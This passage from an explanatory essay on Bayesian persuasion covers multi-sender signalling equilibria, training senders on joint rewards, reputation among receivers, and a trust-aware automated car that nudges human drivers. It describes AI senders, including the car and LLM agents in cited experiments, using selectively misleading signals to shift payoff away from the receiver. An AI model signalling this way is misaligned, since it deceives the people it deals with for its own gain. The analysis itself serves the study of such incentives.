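| Who proposes | Bargaining | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same agent | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The agents take turns | 0.40 | 0.49 |

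A correlation can be high even when the predictions are well off, and 0.49 is about halfway between the fair payoff and the selfish one. Lin and colleagues write that ten of the twelve runs ended near 0.33 and two near 0.66. Those results would average 0.39, which fits the bargaining game but not persuasion. The persuasion figure has a standard deviation of 0.17, as a nearly even mix of fair and selfish outcomes would. Taking turns therefore moved about 0.17 from the proposer to the other agent, half of the predicted amount. The models had probably read about both games, and they weren't learning from reward, so this is weak evidence about trained senders and receivers.

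### A second sender

A receiver with another source of information may not need to bargain. Suppose two professors know the same students and both want every student hired. If both write honest letters, neither can gain by exaggerating, because the recruiter would rely on the other's letters, so honesty is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for one professor to use the usual best scheme while the other says nothing. Each professor then gets 2/3, compared with 1/3 when both are honest, and neither could get more students hired by changing strategy.

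Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, proved that an honest equilibrium exists if the receiver has a single best action in every state and the senders have enough signals. Any $n-1$ of the $n$ senders must have enough signals between them to identify the best action, so that the receiver can still find it if one sender deviates. For 16 actions, three senders need four signals each, and five senders need only two each.

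The senders need not reach this equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for outcomes where no sender could gain from a small change to its signalling scheme, and found some that were better for the senders than full revelation. The receiver can't have gained from these outcomes, because full revelation gives it the most it can get. Hossain and colleagues also proved that finding even one sender's best reply to another is NP-hard, so learning senders are less likely to reach a true equilibrium.

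Rivalry protects the receiver better when the senders want different things. If the second sender wants the recruiter to hire nobody, full honesty is the only equilibrium outcome. Unless that sender reveals everything, the professor can recommend every strong student and a few weak ones, and some of the weak ones will get jobs. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar but more general result for senders whose payoffs always sum to zero and who have enough signals.

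The senders don't have to be complete opposites. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires only that some weighted average of the senders' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the receiver's payoff to within $\varepsilon$ for every action in every state. Suppose the professor gets 1 whenever the recruiter hires a student, while a cautious colleague gets 1 if the student is strong and loses 3 if the student is weak. Their average payoff is 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one, which exactly matches the recruiter's payoffs, although neither sender shares them.

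This helps because the recruiter would learn the truth if either of the two switched to full honesty, so the outcome would be the same whichever one switched. In equilibrium neither gains from switching, so full honesty can't raise their average payoff. That average equals the recruiter's payoff, so the recruiter must already be doing as well as it would under honesty. When the average matches the recruiter's payoff only approximately, the recruiter falls short by at most $2\varepsilon$.

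Competition also raises the total payoff if the total includes the colleague. With honest letters, each of the three agents gets 1/3, for a total of 1. Under the professor's best scheme, the professor gets 2/3, the recruiter gets 0 and the colleague loses 2/3, for a total of 0. The professor and the recruiter together get 2/3 in both cases.

The theorem assumes that the senders commit publicly, that the receiver responds optimally, and that a perfectly aligned sender could lead the receiver to its best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a version without the last assumption, in which the receiver evaluates all the senders and then deals only with the best one. In equilibrium, the receiver does almost as well as it would with a perfectly aligned sender.

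One experiment tested whether real preferences might meet the matching condition by having a language model rate films under 100 variants of a prompt. The best weighted average of these ratings had 71 percent less squared error against average human ratings than the best single variant did. This is encouraging, but the theorem needs a close match in every possible case, which a low average error doesn't ensure. The experiment also involved no competition between senders. In separate simulations of the selection game, the receiver always did at least as well as the theory predicted. Adding senders doesn't help if they all share a bias, like the two professors who want everyone hired.

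### Training the sender on both rewards

A designer who controls the sender can train it on the sum of both agents' rewards. Lin and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but did not try it. In the letter game, the effect depends on whether the professor's gain from a weak hire, $g$, exceeds the recruiter's loss, $L$.

If $g$ is below $L$, honesty maximizes the total payoff, so this training raises both the total and the recruiter's share compared with the sender's selfish scheme. The sender also no longer needs to commit to a scheme, because he doesn't want weak students to get jobs. If $g$ equals $L$, as in the original game, he is indifferent to whether weak students get jobs, and training could leave him anywhere between honest and selfish.

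If $g$ is above $L$, a professor trained to maximize welfare wants every student hired, just as a selfish one does, so the training changes nothing. He uses the selfish scheme if he can commit to it, and otherwise his letters persuade no one and the total payoff is zero. Training a sender to maximize welfare can therefore produce no welfare unless something also keeps its signals credible.

The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues' negotiation experiments, where giving both agents the total reward as their objective raised that total even without a communication channel. But a designer who controls only the sender still faces a selfish receiver.

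### Reputation among receivers

Receivers who pool their records can catch a sender that does not follow its announced policy. Suppose the professor announces that he recommends half of the weak students but actually recommends all of them. Among 100 hires, recruiters would expect about 50 strong students but find about 33, a gap of more than three standard deviations. A single recruiter with five hires could easily attribute the shortfall to bad luck. Smaller lies require more data to detect, so if he recommends 60 percent of weak students, recruiters need to pool well over a thousand hires for equally strong evidence.

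If the professor must keep to his announced scheme, the total payoff rises from 0 under silence to 2/3, but he gets all of the increase. The recruiters gain only if they also use their records to reward more honest senders, or if they become known for refusing bad deals. The 2025 bargaining paper cites an evolutionary model of take-it-or-leave-it offers in which fairness could evolve when proposers knew which deals a responder had accepted before. Lin and colleagues have not trained senders and receivers under either kind of reputation.

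### Signals to a driver with limited trust

A sender can also adjust its signals to a receiver that only partly believes them. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) studies an automated car and a human driver who reach an intersection at the same time. The car intends to go 20 percent of the time and to stop otherwise, and it signals by nudging forward. The driver can go or wait until the way is clear.

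The driver gains 1 by pressing ahead if the car stops and loses 3 if it goes. By waiting, the driver loses 1 if the car stops and nothing if it goes. The car gets 1 when the driver waits and −1 when the driver presses ahead, whatever the car intended to do.

Like the sceptical recruiter, the driver moves only a fraction $\theta$, the trust level, of the way from the prior belief to the correct one. The driver waits only if they believe the car is at least 40 percent likely to go. Below a trust level of 0.25, no nudge can make the driver wait. At 0.6, the car can nudge in up to 22 percent of the cases where it is going to stop, and at full trust in up to 37.5 percent. The payoffs in the table follow from these numbers.

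| Signals | Driver | Car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Honest | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Car's best scheme, trust 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Car's best scheme, full trust | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

All three kinds of signal raise the total by 1 compared with silence. The total is the same for all three because each misleading nudge moves 2 from the driver to the car. If there is enough trust for the signals to work, the level of trust affects only the split. The driver does best when trust is just above 0.25, where only an almost honest car can convince the driver. With any less trust, the signals fail and the total drops to −0.80.

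At a trust level of 0.6, the car's best scheme makes the driver wait 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when it signals honestly. In Peng and colleagues' model, the extra waiting happens only when the car was going to stop anyway and the driver could have gone ahead without harm, but they present it as safer driving.

They also simulated eight automated cars and eight human-driven ones on a figure-of-eight track. When the automated cars adjusted their signals for trust, there were no collisions, and drivers waited at 38 percent of crossings. When the cars wrongly assumed full trust, their nudges were too short to persuade the drivers to wait, and 20.3 percent of crossings ended in a collision. The simulation did not include an honest car, which, according to the model, would also have avoided collisions. The "human" drivers were programs that followed the trust formula, with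 a fixed trust level that the adjusted cars knew in advance. The results therefore confirm the calculations but don't show how people would respond.
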